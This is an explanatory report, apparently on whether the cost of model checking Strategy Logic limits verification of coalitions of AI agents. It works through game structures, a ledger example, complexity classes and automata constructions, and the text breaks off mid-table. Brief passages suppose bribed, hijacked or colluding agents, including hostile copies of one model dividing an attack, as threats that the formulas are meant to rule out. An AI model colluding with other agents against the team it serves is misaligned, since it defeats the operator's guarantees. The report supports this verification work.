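# Does the cost of model checking Strategy Logic limit what can be verified about coalitions of AI agents?

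## What does it mean to verify what a coalition can guarantee?

Strategy Logic is a formal language for stating what groups of agents can guarantee, whatever the other agents do. An agent is anything that picks actions, such as a process on a chip, a train controller, a voter, or a language model with access to tools. In *A Look Back at Strategy Logic*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026) recall how they introduced the language in 2007 for games on graphs. They argue that the spread of agentic software makes such a logic central to research on agent behaviour, because a strategy describes mathematically what an agent does.

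A model checker is a program that takes a finite model of a system and a sentence in a formal language, and decides whether the sentence is true of the model. Here, the sentence describes what a coalition can guarantee. A coalition is a set of agents that choose their strategies together. It can guarantee an outcome if it has strategies that produce the outcome whatever the agents outside it do.

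Testing provides weaker assurance than verification because it covers only the cases tried. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, cite a safety benchmark of 2,000 test cases on which none of 16 popular language-model agents scored above 60%. Newer agents may well do better, but even a perfect score would apply only to those 2,000 cases. Some faults appear only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Outsiders also often cannot see what testing took place. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no published internal safety results for 25 of 30 deployed agents. When several agents interact, tests cover even less of their possible behavior, since each can react to the others in ways that no tester tried. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists adversarial testing of multiple agents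 working together among its research priorities.

Model checking replaces sampling with an exhaustive search. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, describes a checker as a specification language, an encoding of the system as a state machine, and a procedure that searches the whole state space. If the property fails, most checkers also print a counterexample, a run of the system that shows how it fails. Clarke notes that some people use the method for this feature alone. Engineers have applied model checking to circuits, communication protocols and device drivers.

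Model checking produces a proof about a model of the system. If a deployed agent can do something that the model leaves out, the proof does not cover it. Lighter methods inspect a live system as it runs. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses this approach for negotiating language-model agents. Its software checks each concrete message against fixed rules, which is faster than model checking but does not prove anything about the full state space.

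### A model in which everyone acts at once

The standard model for agents that act simultaneously is the concurrent game structure, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), set out in full. It consists of

- a finite set of agents;
- a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state;
- for each agent, a finite set of actions;
- a transition function, which takes a state and a joint action (one action for every agent) and returns exactly one next state;
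- a labelling, which lists the basic facts that hold in each state.

A small example makes this concrete. A worker agent either goes or pauses. An auditor agent checks ledger 1 or ledger 2. An outside agent, which neither of them controls, writes to ledger 1 or ledger 2. All three choose at the same moment. The system starts in the state "running", and from there the joint action decides what happens:

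| Worker | Auditor checks | Outside agent writes to | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| pause | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | running |
| go | 1 | 1 | done |
| go | 2 | 2 | done |
| go | 1 | 2 | missed |
| go | 2 | 1 | missed |

Once the system reaches "done" or "missed", it stays there whatever the agents do. Each of the three states has eight joint actions, so the structure has 24 transitions.

A history is a finite sequence of states that the system can pass through, such as running, running, done. A run is an infinite sequence of this kind. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every history, so an agent may base its choice on everything that has happened so far. The rule is deterministic, so the same history always produces the same action.

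In the ledger example, histories record states but not actions, so while the system is running, histories differ only in length. A strategy for the auditor is therefore just a list of which ledger to check at each step for as long as the system runs. The auditor learns nothing about the outside agent's habits during the run.

Once all three agents have a strategy, exactly one run is possible. If only the worker and the auditor have fixed theirs, a set of runs remains possible, one for each way the outside agent might behave. Alur and colleagues call these runs the outcomes of the coalition's strategies, and a guarantee is a property that all of them share.

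### Stating what a coalition can enforce

Properties of a single run are the business of linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 as a way to specify programs. It adds four operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- X p: p holds at the next step;
- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("eventually");
- G p: p holds now and at every later step ("always");
- p U q: q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before it ("until").

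Most everyday requirements have a short form in this language. "Nothing bad ever happens" is G ¬bad, a safety property, and "something good eventually happens" is F good, a liveness property. Operators also nest, as in G F p, which means that p keeps recurring for ever.

An LTL formula describes one run, but a system has many, so the classical approach is to check whether all runs satisfy the property or whether at least one does. In the ledger, some run reaches "done" and some run does not, but this doesn't settle whether the worker and the auditor can together ensure that "done" is reached. Alur and colleagues introduced the alternating-time logics ATL and ATL* to express what a coalition can ensure. Their central construct, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, is true in a state if the members of coalition A have strategies such that every outcome of those strategies satisfies the temporal property ψ. If A contains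 all the agents, this means that at least one run from that state satisfies ψ, and if A is empty, it means that all of them do.

The difference matters for the cache-coherence protocol of Gigamax, a shared-memory multiprocessor that Alur and colleagues discuss. An earlier verification effort specified freedom from deadlock by requiring that each processor always has *some* run on which it reaches a memory cell. That requirement can hold even if the processor depends on the cooperation of all the others. If ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ replaces "some run", the formula is true only if processor a can get access whatever the rest of the system does.

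ATL allows only one temporal operator after each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. ATL* allows any LTL formula there, so it can express, for example, that a coalition can ensure that either requests eventually stop or grants keep coming forever. Both logics allow nested coalition formulas.

Now the ledger. The worker and the auditor can enforce "never missed":

⟨⟨worker, auditor⟩⟩ G ¬missed is true in "running".

The worker pauses at every step, so the system stays in the same state and neither the checks nor the writes make any difference. The worker could do this without the auditor. This kind of safety is trivial, and a specification that required nothing more would accept a system that never does any work.

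What the two cannot enforce is that the work gets done:

⟨⟨worker, auditor⟩⟩ F done is false in "running".

This is because every pair of strategies they could choose can fail. If the worker's strategy is to pause for ever, the system never reaches "done". Otherwise there is a first step at which the worker goes, and the auditor's strategy is to check one particular ledger at that step, say ledger 1. The outside agent has a strategy that writes to ledger 2 at exactly that step, in which case the run ends in "missed" and stays there. Testing could easily suggest otherwise, because a worker that goes at once and an auditor that checks ledger 1 would pass every trial if the outside agent happened to write to ledger 1 each time.

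The outside agent cannot keep the system from ever reaching "done". Whatever strategy it fixes, it writes to a particular ledger at the first step, and the system reaches "done" immediately if the worker plays go and the auditor checks that ledger. So neither side can guarantee the outcome it wants. Alur and colleagues give a similar two-player example and point out that this situation cannot arise when agents take turns, because the remaining agents can then prevent any property that a coalition cannot enforce. When moves are simultaneous, the side that has to commit to its strategy first is at a disadvantage, so it is useful to have a logic that, like Strategy Logic, names strategies individually and fixes the order in which the agents choose them.

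*The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2026) describes two families into which requirements on real systems tend to fall. Functionality properties require that honest agents can achieve a promised result, and security properties require that malicious agents cannot do a particular harm. The ledger fails the functionality test because the coalition cannot guarantee "done". It passes a security test because the worker may pause, so the outside agent cannot force "missed" by itself.

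To check what a coalition can guarantee in ATL, Alur and colleagues work backwards over the states, because there are infinitely many histories and so infinitely many strategies to try one by one. The basic step takes a set of target states and finds every state from which the coalition has some combination of actions that leads immediately into the target, whatever the other agents do.

To check "eventually done", the program starts with the set {done} and repeats this step until it adds no new states. From "running", pausing leads back to "running" and going may lead to "missed", so the step adds nothing. The final set is {done}, which does not include the starting state, so the answer is no. To check "never missed", the program starts with {running, done} and removes any state from which the coalition cannot guarantee staying in the set. Pausing keeps the system in the set, so the program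 removes nothing and the answer is yes.

### What an answer costs

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how the time or memory they require grows with the length n of the input. Six of these classes come up often in work on strategic logics.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | time at most a fixed power of n, such as n² | checking an ATL formula |
| PSPACE | memory at most a fixed power of n; time may be exponential | checking an LTL formula |
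| EXPTIME | time at most exponential in a fixed power of n | deciding whether a formula of CTL, the "some run / all runs" logic that ATL extends, has any model at all |
| 2EXPTIME | time with an exponential in the exponent | checking an ATL* formula |
| Non-elementary | no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time | checking a Strategy Logic formula |
| Undecidable | no algorithm gives the right answer on every input | checking an ATL formula when agents see only part of the state but remember all they have seen |

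Alur and colleagues proved the results for ATL and ATL*. *Model checking* (2019) gives the results for LTL and CTL, and Galimullin and colleagues give the undecidable case. The entry for Strategy Logic comes from *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011). A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Checking ATL* is complete for 2EXPTIME, so no algorithm can bring the worst case down to a single exponential.

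The gaps between the classes are large. For n = 10, n² is 100, 2ⁿ is 1,024, and 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits. These bounds are for the worst input of a given length, though, and many inputs are far easier.

The input length n also combines the sizes of the model and the formula, and running time can depend on the two very differently. For LTL, *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) cites an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the size of the formula but linear in the size of the model. Emerson and colleagues think this exponential growth may be tolerable because the formula is usually small and the model very large. For ATL, the backward search takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula, so it is linear in each.

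The time needed to model check ATL* can grow much faster with the length of the formula than with the size of the model. The checker first turns the temporal property into an automaton that follows a run and tracks which parts of the property have yet to be satisfied. The number of states in that automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the property. If only the model grows, the automaton stays the same, and Alur and colleagues show that the problem is then in P, although the degree of their polynomial bound grows exponentially with the formula. The gap is wider for Strategy Logic, for which Mogavero and colleagues give an algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the model but non-elementary in the length of the formula.

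Low complexity in the size of the model helps only if the model is small enough to handle, and often it is not. Emerson and colleagues call this problem state explosion, because n processes with m states each can have mⁿ combined states. Ten agents with ten internal states each can have ten billion. In concurrent game structures, the number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If twenty agents have five actions each, each state has about 95 trillion joint actions. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) draws the usual conclusion for LTL and CTL that complexity in practice depends mainly on the model, because people can usually express what they want in a small formula.

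That conclusion may not carry over to Strategy Logic, where the complexity of model checking grows much faster with the size of the formula and is non-elementary. This complexity may set the limit on what can be verified about coalitions of AI agents, or other obstacles may stop the work sooner, such as the size of the model, agents that see only part of the system or act at random, or the lack of any model that faithfully describes the agents in use.

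## What can Strategy Logic state that simpler logics cannot?

An ATL* formula such as ⟨⟨worker, auditor⟩⟩ F done asserts that suitable strategies exist, but it gives them no names, so the rest of a specification cannot refer back to them. Some requirements need that reference. Suppose agent 1 must have a single strategy that keeps p true when agent 2 helps in one way and keeps q true when agent 2 helps in another. The formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G p ∧ ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G q is too weak, because agent 1 could use one strategy for p and a different one for q. In 2007, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, in *Strategy Logic*, pointed out that no ATL* formula captures the stronger requirement. They wrote it with a variable for each strategy:

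∃x (∃y₁ (G p)(x, y₁) ∧ ∃y₂ (G q)(x, y₂))

Here (G p)(x, y₁) means that p always holds on the single run that results when agent 1 follows x and agent 2 follows y₁. The variable x occurs in both halves, so both refer to the same strategy.

Chatterjee and colleagues developed Strategy Logic mainly to describe equilibria. ATL and its relatives suit games in which agents either cooperate fully or oppose each other fully, but they wanted to reason about agents whose goals overlap only in part. For the games they studied, in which two players take turns, they could also translate the existence of an equilibrium into ATL*, although the translated formula may be doubly exponentially longer.

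Mogavero and colleagues extended the logic to any number of agents that act at the same time. They also removed two restrictions from the 2007 version, in which two players could not share a strategy, and one player could not change strategy during a run unless the other did too. "SL" usually refers to this extended version, as it does here.

### Choosing a strategy and following it

SL adds three constructs to LTL:

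- ∃x φ: there is a strategy x that makes φ true;
- ∀x φ: φ is true whichever strategy x is;
- (a, x) φ: φ is true when agent a follows strategy x.

*Hyper Strategy Logic* (2024) describes Strategy Logic as separating the quantification of a strategy from its binding to an agent. A quantifier introduces a strategy without fixing which agent uses it, and a binding then assigns it to an agent. Mogavero and colleagues write the two quantifiers as ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ and ⟦x⟧, but this report uses ∃ and ∀ because they are harder to confuse with the coalition brackets of ATL.

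Whether a formula is true depends on an assignment, which records the current strategy of each variable and each agent. The formula ∃x φ is true if φ is true for some strategy assigned to x, and ∀x φ is true if φ is true for every strategy assigned to x. The binding (a, x) gives agent a the strategy assigned to x, replacing any strategy a had before.

Temporal operators such as F and G are evaluated on a run, so they have a meaning only once every agent has a strategy. Together, these strategies determine a single run, on which the LTL part of the formula has its usual meaning.

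Bindings may also appear inside temporal operators, which lets an agent change course midway. Mogavero and colleagues give the example

∃x ∃y ∀z ∃w (a, x)(b, y)(c, z) G (c, w) G ¬fail.

Agent c starts with z. At every point of the resulting run, if c switched to w from then on while a and b carried on as before, the system would never fail.

Any ATL* coalition formula translates directly. The coalition's strategies get "there exists", everyone else's get "for all", and the bindings connect them to the agents. For the ledger, ⟨⟨worker, auditor⟩⟩ F done becomes

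∃x ∃y ∀z (worker, x)(auditor, y)(outsider, z) F done.

The two are equivalent because, once x and y are fixed, every possible run results from some strategy z. According to Mogavero and colleagues, ATL* corresponds exactly to the SL formulas that obey three restrictions: no two agents share a variable, each block of quantifiers governs a single goal, and the block switches between "exists" and "for all" at most once. An SL formula can express something ATL* cannot only if it breaks at least one of these restrictions.

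### Two auditors with one strategy

Adding a second auditor to the ledger system shows the effect of sharing. If the worker goes, the system now moves to "done" when at least one auditor checks the ledger that the outside agent writes to, and to "missed" when neither does. Pausing still leaves the system in "running", and "done" and "missed" are still permanent.

If the auditors may have different strategies, the coalition can enforce "done":

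∃w ∃x ∃y ∀z (worker, w)(auditor 1, x)(auditor 2, y)(outsider, z) F done is true in "running".

Let w go at once, x check ledger 1 and y check ledger 2. Wherever the outside agent writes, one of the auditors is looking. Now require both auditors to follow the same strategy:

∃w ∃x ∀z (worker, w)(auditor 1, x)(auditor 2, x)(outsider, z) F done is false in "running".

Both auditors apply x to the same history and get the same action, so they always check the same ledger and the second adds nothing. The outside agent can write to the other ledger at the first step when the worker goes, just as it could against a single auditor. This formula differs from the first only in using one variable for both auditors instead of two. ATL* has no notation for giving two agents the same strategy, and its formula ⟨⟨worker, auditor 1, auditor 2⟩⟩ F done is equivalent to the first formula.

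### Does this describe copies of one AI model?

Sharing a variable fits several copies of one language model if the copies receive the same input at every step and respond to it deterministically. An SL strategy takes only the history of the whole system as input, so the action it gives cannot depend on which agent is using it. Adding role labels to the state would not help, because both auditors would read the same labels.

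Deployed copies usually receive different inputs, such as a prompt that names a role or the results of their own tool calls, so a single rule can produce different actions. *Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Games with Partial Observation* (Bouyer, Markey and Vester, 2014) models networks of identical devices that each apply the same rule to their own view of the network, so "my left neighbour" refers to a different device for each. If the two auditors faced the ledgers from opposite sides, the common rule "check the ledger on your left" would get both ledgers checked. In SL, the auditors would then have two different strategies, and the formula would need a variable for each. Bouyer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always decide whether some single rule yields an equilibrium for any number of copies.

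Copies may also differ by chance, since language models commonly sample their outputs. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that two agents that sample independently from the same distribution over K options pick different options with probability at most 1 − 1/K. With two ledgers, this bound is one half. If each auditor tosses a fair coin to choose a ledger, both miss the outside agent's ledger a quarter of the time, so the worker succeeds three times out of four. A shared deterministic strategy cannot guarantee that success rate, but the rate is still not a guarantee in the sense of SL.

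In experiments, copies of a model sometimes behave as if they shared one strategy. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a Qwen model divide eight targets between them in ten steps without communicating, where a target counted only if exactly one copy chose it. With the sampling temperature at 0, which removes most of the randomness, the copies never finished, whether their prompts were identical or labelled one copy Leader and the other Follower. The labels did not specify which targets belonged to which copy, so both kept choosing the same one. At a temperature of 0.7, the success rate was 40.7% with a standard prompt and 99.3% with a prompt that instructed each copy to derive a division of labour from its role and the scene.

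The outcome also depends on which language model the agents use. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paired copies of the same model in one-shot games and told each copy that the other player was the same model. In games that reward players for choosing different actions, several open-weight models came close to the worst possible joint outcome, while the two stronger hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better.

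When two agents run the same model, whether they should share a strategy variable depends on whether they are teammates or attackers. Sharing is the cautious assumption when checking what a team can guarantee, because if a shared strategy achieves the goal, separate strategies can too, since they may be equal. Attackers should each have their own variable, because a formula that gives several hostile copies one shared strategy leaves out every attack in which they divide the work.

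### The Nash equilibrium formula

The next restriction to drop is the single goal. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose the agents a₁, …, aₙ have goals ψ₁, …, ψₙ, each an LTL property that the run either satisfies or does not. Let B stand for the list of bindings (a₁, x₁) … (aₙ, xₙ), and let B[i] stand for the same list except that agent aᵢ follows yᵢ instead of xᵢ. Mogavero and colleagues then express the existence of an equilibrium as

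∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ ⋀ᵢ (B[i] ψᵢ → B ψᵢ).

Clause by clause, this means:

- ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ: there are strategies, one for each agent, which form the proposed equilibrium;
- ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ: whatever alternatives the agents might consider,
- ⋀ᵢ: for each agent i taken separately,
- B[i] ψᵢ: if agent i achieves its goal by switching to yᵢ while all the others stay with the proposal,
- → B ψᵢ: then it already achieves that goal without switching.

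With n agents, the formula compares n + 1 runs: one in which every agent follows the proposal, and one for each agent that might deviate. The formula has to reuse the same strategies x₁, …, xₙ across these runs, which is why they need names.

The formula is easy to satisfy with strategies that nobody would want. An implication is true if its first part is false, so the formula holds for any agent that cannot reach its goal by changing only its own strategy. In the original ledger with one auditor, suppose the worker and the auditor aim for "done" and the outside agent aims for "missed". The worker always pauses, the auditor always checks ledger 1 and the outside agent always writes to ledger 2. No goal is met, and no agent can reach its goal by changing strategy alone. If the worker goes, the result is "missed", and if either of the others changes ledgers, the worker is still pausing. This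 is a Nash equilibrium in which the system does no work. A useful specification therefore also has to include the desired outcome, for example by adding B F done to the conjunction.

The formula can also hold when one agent could harm another without making its own result worse. Mogavero and colleagues model a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two accomplices are interrogated repeatedly and each wants only to stay free. If both remain silent forever, both stay free. This is an equilibrium because neither can do better. But if one testifies, that accomplice still stays free and the other goes to jail. To exclude such cases, Mogavero and colleagues define a "stability profile", in which no agent can spoil another's success by a change that leaves its own result the same. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) has a related notion, immunity, which limits how much a deviating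 group can reduce the payoff of agents outside it.

In some games the formula is false. Mogavero and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors that continues until somebody wins. Every fixed deterministic strategy loses to some other strategy, so a player who is not winning can always do better by switching. Game theorists normally let the players randomise, which restores an equilibrium in the ordinary one-round game. In 2026, Chatterjee and colleagues argued that deterministic strategies therefore miss the essence of simultaneous choice, and said this was why they had earlier kept to games with turns.

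### Four requirements for a deployment

An operator who deploys a team of agents might want assurance that the team succeeds whatever outsiders do, that no agent gains by deviating alone, that no small group gains by colluding, and that the team can respond to whatever an outsider commits to. SL can state each of these four properties in a short formula. In the table, B is again the list that binds each agent to its strategy, and B[C] is the same list except that every member of group C follows its alternative strategy y.

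| Requirement | Formula | Alternations |
|---|---|---|
| The team achieves ψ whatever outsiders do | ∃x₁ … ∃xₘ ∀z₁ … ∀zᵣ B ψ | 1 |
| No agent gains by deviating alone | ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ ⋀ᵢ (B[i] ψᵢ → B ψᵢ) | 1 |
| Nobody gains from collusion by a group of up to k agents | ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ ⋀ (B[C] ψᵢ → B ψᵢ), for every group C of at most k agents and every i in C | 1 |
| The team can respond to whatever an outsider commits to | ∀z ∃x₁ … ∃xₘ B ψ | 1 |
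| The same, while a second outsider remains free to act | ∀z ∃x₁ … ∃xₘ ∀w B ψ | 2 |

The last column counts alternations, which are switches between "exists" and "for all", because the worst-case complexity of model checking rises with them. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as one block. Negation swaps "exists" and "for all", as does being on the left side of an implication. A subformula that is a complete sentence, with all its variables quantified and all its agents bound, counts as a basic fact. Mogavero and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence of the form ∀x ∃y (…) F φ, where φ is itself a sentence that starts with ∀x ∃y. The whole sentence has one alternation, not three, because a checker can first find the states where φ is true and then treat φ as a label.

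The second and third formulas assert only that suitable strategies exist. They do not show that the deployed agents follow them.

**Collusion.** There are two common definitions of a group's gain. Under the strict one, the requirement fails if any member of the group can do better, even at the expense of the other members. Under the lenient one, it fails only if the group as a whole profits, which many authors take to mean that every member does. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) calls the strict version "strong k-resilience", while *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* calls it just "resilience". Both versions amount to Nash equilibrium for k = 1 but differ for larger groups, as *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) points out. The formula in the table is the strict version.

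The choice between the lenient and strict definitions matters in the ledger with two auditors. If the worker goes at once and the auditors check different ledgers, the system reaches "done" and the outside agent fails to get "missed". No agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. But if the outside agent writes to ledger 2 and the second auditor agrees to check ledger 1, the system ends in "missed", so the outside agent gains and the auditor loses. The lenient definition excludes this joint change because the auditor had no reason of its own to take part. The strict definition includes it, so an operator who worries about bribed or hijacked agents will want the strict one.

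The collusion formula can become very long because it needs a separate implication for each member of each group. With ten agents there are 10 groups of one, 55 groups of at most two, 175 of at most three, and 1,023 of any size. For k = 3, the formula needs 460 implications. The number of groups grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of agents if k is fixed, and exponentially if k may be as large as the whole team.

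However, the formula always has n existential quantifiers followed by n universal ones, and so a single alternation, whether k is 1 or 10. A statement that holds for all y₁, …, yₙ can be a conjunction of any number of parts, so every group can reuse the same n alternative strategies.

**Responses.** A response requirement reverses the order of choice. In the original ledger with one auditor, the team cannot guarantee "done", but

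∀z ∃x ∃y (worker, x)(auditor, y)(outsider, z) F done is true in "running",

because the auditor can match its first check to z. The order of the quantifiers permits this: x and y may depend on z, whereas in the guarantee formula they may not. Taken literally, they may depend on all of z, including what the outside agent would do later, which no real auditor could know. With a single outsider, ATL* can express the same thing as ¬⟨⟨outsider⟩⟩ G ¬done.

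ATL* cannot express that an agent has a successful response when one outsider commits to a strategy first and another chooses afterwards. Mogavero and colleagues prove this with the SL sentence ∀x ∃y ∀z (a, x)(b, y)(c, z) X p and two small games for three agents. In the first game, p holds at the next step if b picks the same action as a, so b can always succeed by copying a. In the second, a has an extra action, and when a plays it, c can prevent p whatever b does. The SL sentence is therefore true in the first game and false in the second, while no ATL* sentence distinguishes the two.

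No ATL* formula distinguishes the two games. An ATL* coalition chooses all its strategies together, before the other agents choose. ATL* can therefore express whether a and b can succeed by committing jointly, or whether b has a good reply once both a and c have chosen. Both conditions hold in each game. The games differ in whether b can reply to a without knowing what c will do, and expressing that requires a second quantifier alternation.

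More alternations appear when a specification includes assumptions about how the other side reasons. An operator may not need a guarantee against every outsider, only against outsiders who look after their own interests. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman write a condition of this kind for two players as

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ((∀x₂ ψ₂(x₂, y₁)) → ψ₁(x₁, y₁)).

Strategy Logic can state that player 1 has a strategy that achieves ψ₁ against every strategy of player 2 that guarantees ψ₂. A strategy guarantees ψ₂ if it achieves ψ₂ against all strategies of player 1. This "for all" is on the left of an implication, so it counts as "exists", and the formula has two quantifier alternations. If player 2 needs to secure ψ₂ only against strategies that guarantee ψ₁, the formula has three alternations, and each further level of "I know that you know" adds another. Chatterjee and colleagues report a game in which going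 from the first level to the second changes whether player 1 can win.

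## Why does checking Strategy Logic cost so much?

A program can check an ATL formula by working backwards over the states, without representing a whole strategy. This no longer works when one strategy appears in several goals, as in the Nash equilibrium formula, because an action that helps achieve one goal may prevent another. The program then has to keep track of the strategies themselves, and there are infinitely many of them.

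In 2007, Chatterjee and colleagues got around this by encoding strategies as infinite trees and using automata to process whole sets of trees at once. They drew on Michael Rabin's solution to Church's problem of building a circuit that meets a logical specification, and on Pnueli and Rosner's work on building programs from LTL formulas. Mogavero and colleagues use the same approach for SL. The method always gives the right answer eventually, but the automata can become enormous.

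### Strategies as labelled trees

Each node of the tree stands for a history. In the original ledger with one auditor, the root is the history "running" and has three children, one for each state that could come next. A strategy labels every node with an action, so if a formula has three strategy variables, every node has three labels. Together, these actions determine the next node of the run. If the root is labeled "go" for the worker, "check 1" for the auditor and "write to 2" for the outside agent, the run continues to the "missed" child.

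A tree automaton is a finite machine that moves down a tree from its root. At each node it reads the label and sends copies of itself to some of the children. Each state has a rank between 1 and h, where h is called the automaton's index. The automaton accepts a tree if, on every infinite branch that the copies follow, the lowest rank that recurs infinitely often is even.

The automaton needs only one state, of rank 1, to check F done. If the history at the current node ends in "done", the copy stops and accepts. Otherwise it uses the three actions to determine the next child and moves there. A copy that never reaches "done" visits only rank 1, which is odd, so the automaton rejects the tree.

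The checker builds such an automaton for every part of the formula, from the inside out. Each one accepts exactly the trees whose strategies make that part true. Most constructs of SL are cheap:

- **And, or:** the checker joins two automata under a new starting state, so their sizes add up.
- **Not:** it swaps "and" with "or" in the automaton's rules and shifts the ranks, which adds no states.
- **Temporal operators:** these need one additional state each. For example, p U q unfolds into "q holds now, or p holds now and p U q holds at the next step".
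- **Binding (a, x):** the automaton uses the action written for x as the action of agent a, which again adds no states.

### Where the exponentials come from

Quantifiers take the most computation. Suppose the checker has an automaton for φ that reads trees labeled with actions for x. For ∃x φ, it needs a second automaton that reads trees without those labels and accepts a tree if the labels can be filled in so that the first automaton accepts the result.

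The old automaton may send several copies of itself to the same node, and the copies work independently. If each copy filled in the missing action separately, two of them could choose different actions at the same history, and x would no longer be one strategy. The checker therefore first converts the automaton into a nondeterministic one, which sends exactly one copy to each child. That copy has to track everything the separate copies were doing. According to Mogavero and colleagues, an automaton with n states and index h can grow to 2^O(h·n·log n) states.

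If we ignore the index and the hidden constant, converting an automaton with n states produces one with nⁿ states. An automaton with 5 states then becomes one with 3,125, and a second conversion produces an automaton whose number of states has 10,922 digits.

A second "exists" directly after the first needs no new conversion, because the automaton is already nondeterministic. A switch to "for all" does. The checker treats ∀z φ as ¬∃z ¬φ, and negating a nondeterministic automaton generally produces one that again sends several copies to the same node. For the ledger formula ∃x ∃y ∀z (worker, x)(auditor, y)(outsider, z) F done, the steps are:

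| Step | Operation | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build the automaton for ¬F done with its three bindings | small |
| 2 | Convert it to a nondeterministic automaton | may grow exponentially |
| 3 | Fill in the actions for z, which gives ∃z ¬F done | unchanged |
| 4 | Negate, which gives ∀z F done | unchanged |
| 5 | Convert to a nondeterministic automaton again | may grow exponentially |
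| 6 | Fill in the actions for y and then for x | unchanged |

The formula has two blocks of quantifiers and needs two conversions, regardless of the coalition's size. In general, a formula with k alternations has k + 1 blocks, which lead to up to k + 1 nested exponentials.

### Cost in the formula and cost in the model

The checker ends up with an automaton that reads trees without any actions, and tests whether it accepts any tree. It must also check that the tree is the tree of the system's histories, which multiplies the number of automaton states by the number of system states, |S|. The test takes time on the order of nʰ for an automaton with n states and index h. Since |S| is a factor of n, the time includes a factor of |S|ʰ, and h grows with each conversion.

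Mogavero and colleagues arrive at the following bound for a sentence with k alternations:

time ≤ |S|^T(k), where T(0) = m and T(k + 1) = 2^T(k).

Here m is of order ℓ log ℓ, where ℓ is the number of subformulas, and T(k) is a tower of k twos with m at the top. The bound puts the problem in (k + 1)-EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time bounded by a tower of k + 1 exponentials. For one alternation this is 2EXPTIME, the same class as ATL* model checking.

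The bound covers SL[NG], the "nested-goal" fragment, in which quantifiers come in complete blocks. For arbitrary SL formulas, Mogavero and colleagues prove a bound of the same form with m in place of k, so the height of the tower grows with the length of the formula. This growth in height makes the problem non-elementary. In SL[NG], the tower has a fixed height for any fixed number of alternations.

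The same bound shows why the problem is polynomial in the size of the model. If the formula stays the same, the exponent T(k) is a constant, and |S| raised to a constant is a polynomial. But the constant can be absurdly large, as these values for m = 5 show:

| Alternations k | Exponent T(k) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 3 | a number with about 1.3 billion digits |

With an exponent of 32, doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by about 4.3 billion. For the ledger's three states, the bound is already 1.9 quadrillion steps, although a person can settle the ledger formula in a few lines. "Polynomial in the model" means only that the tower comes from the formula, so large models can still be hard to check.

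### Why no algorithm can avoid the tower

Mogavero and colleagues show that model checking SL is hard for any algorithm by translating a problem already known to be hard into SL. A slow algorithm would not be enough to show this, because a faster one might exist.

That problem is satisfiability for quantified propositional temporal logic (QPTL), which extends LTL with quantifiers over propositions and involves no system or agents. A proposition q is an infinite sequence of truth values, one for each time step, and ∃q φ is true if some sequence for q makes φ true. A sentence that quantifies all its propositions is either true or false, and the problem is to determine which. Sistla and colleagues proved in 1987 that this is k-EXPSPACE-hard for sentences with k quantifier alternations, so the memory needed in the worst case grows as a tower of k exponentials.

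To carry this over to SL, Mogavero and colleagues use a system with one agent a, two states and one proposition p. The agent has two actions, "true" and "false". From either state, "true" leads to the state where p holds, and "false" leads to the state where it doesn't. So p holds after a step exactly when the agent played "true" at that step, and a strategy can encode any sequence of truth values, one action at a time.

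The translation replaces each quantified proposition by a quantified strategy:

| QPTL | Strategy Logic |
|---|---|
| q | (a, x_q) X p |
| ∃q φ | ∃x_q, followed by the translation of φ |
| ∀q φ | ∀x_q, followed by the translation of φ |
| and, or, not, X, F, G | unchanged |

### One formula translated by hand

Bouyer, Gardy and Markey (2015), in *Weighted Strategy Logic with Boolean Goals Over One-Counter Games*, use a short QPTL sentence as an example, which in the present notation is

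∀q ∃r G (r ↔ X q).

It states that for every row q there is a row r whose value at each step is q's value one step later. This is true because r can be q shifted by one place.

The translation goes piece by piece. The proposition r becomes (a, x_r) X p. The proposition q becomes (a, x_q) X p, so X q becomes X (a, x_q) X p. The quantifiers become ∀x_q and ∃x_r. Finally, G and X need a run to refer to, so the agent first receives a background strategy x. The result is

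∀x (a, x) ∀x_q ∃x_r G ((a, x_r) X p ↔ X (a, x_q) X p).

Suppose that x always plays "false", so that the background run stays in the state without p. Suppose also that x_q and x_r give these actions along that run:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_q | true | false | true | true |
| x_r | false | true | true | same as x_q at step 4 |

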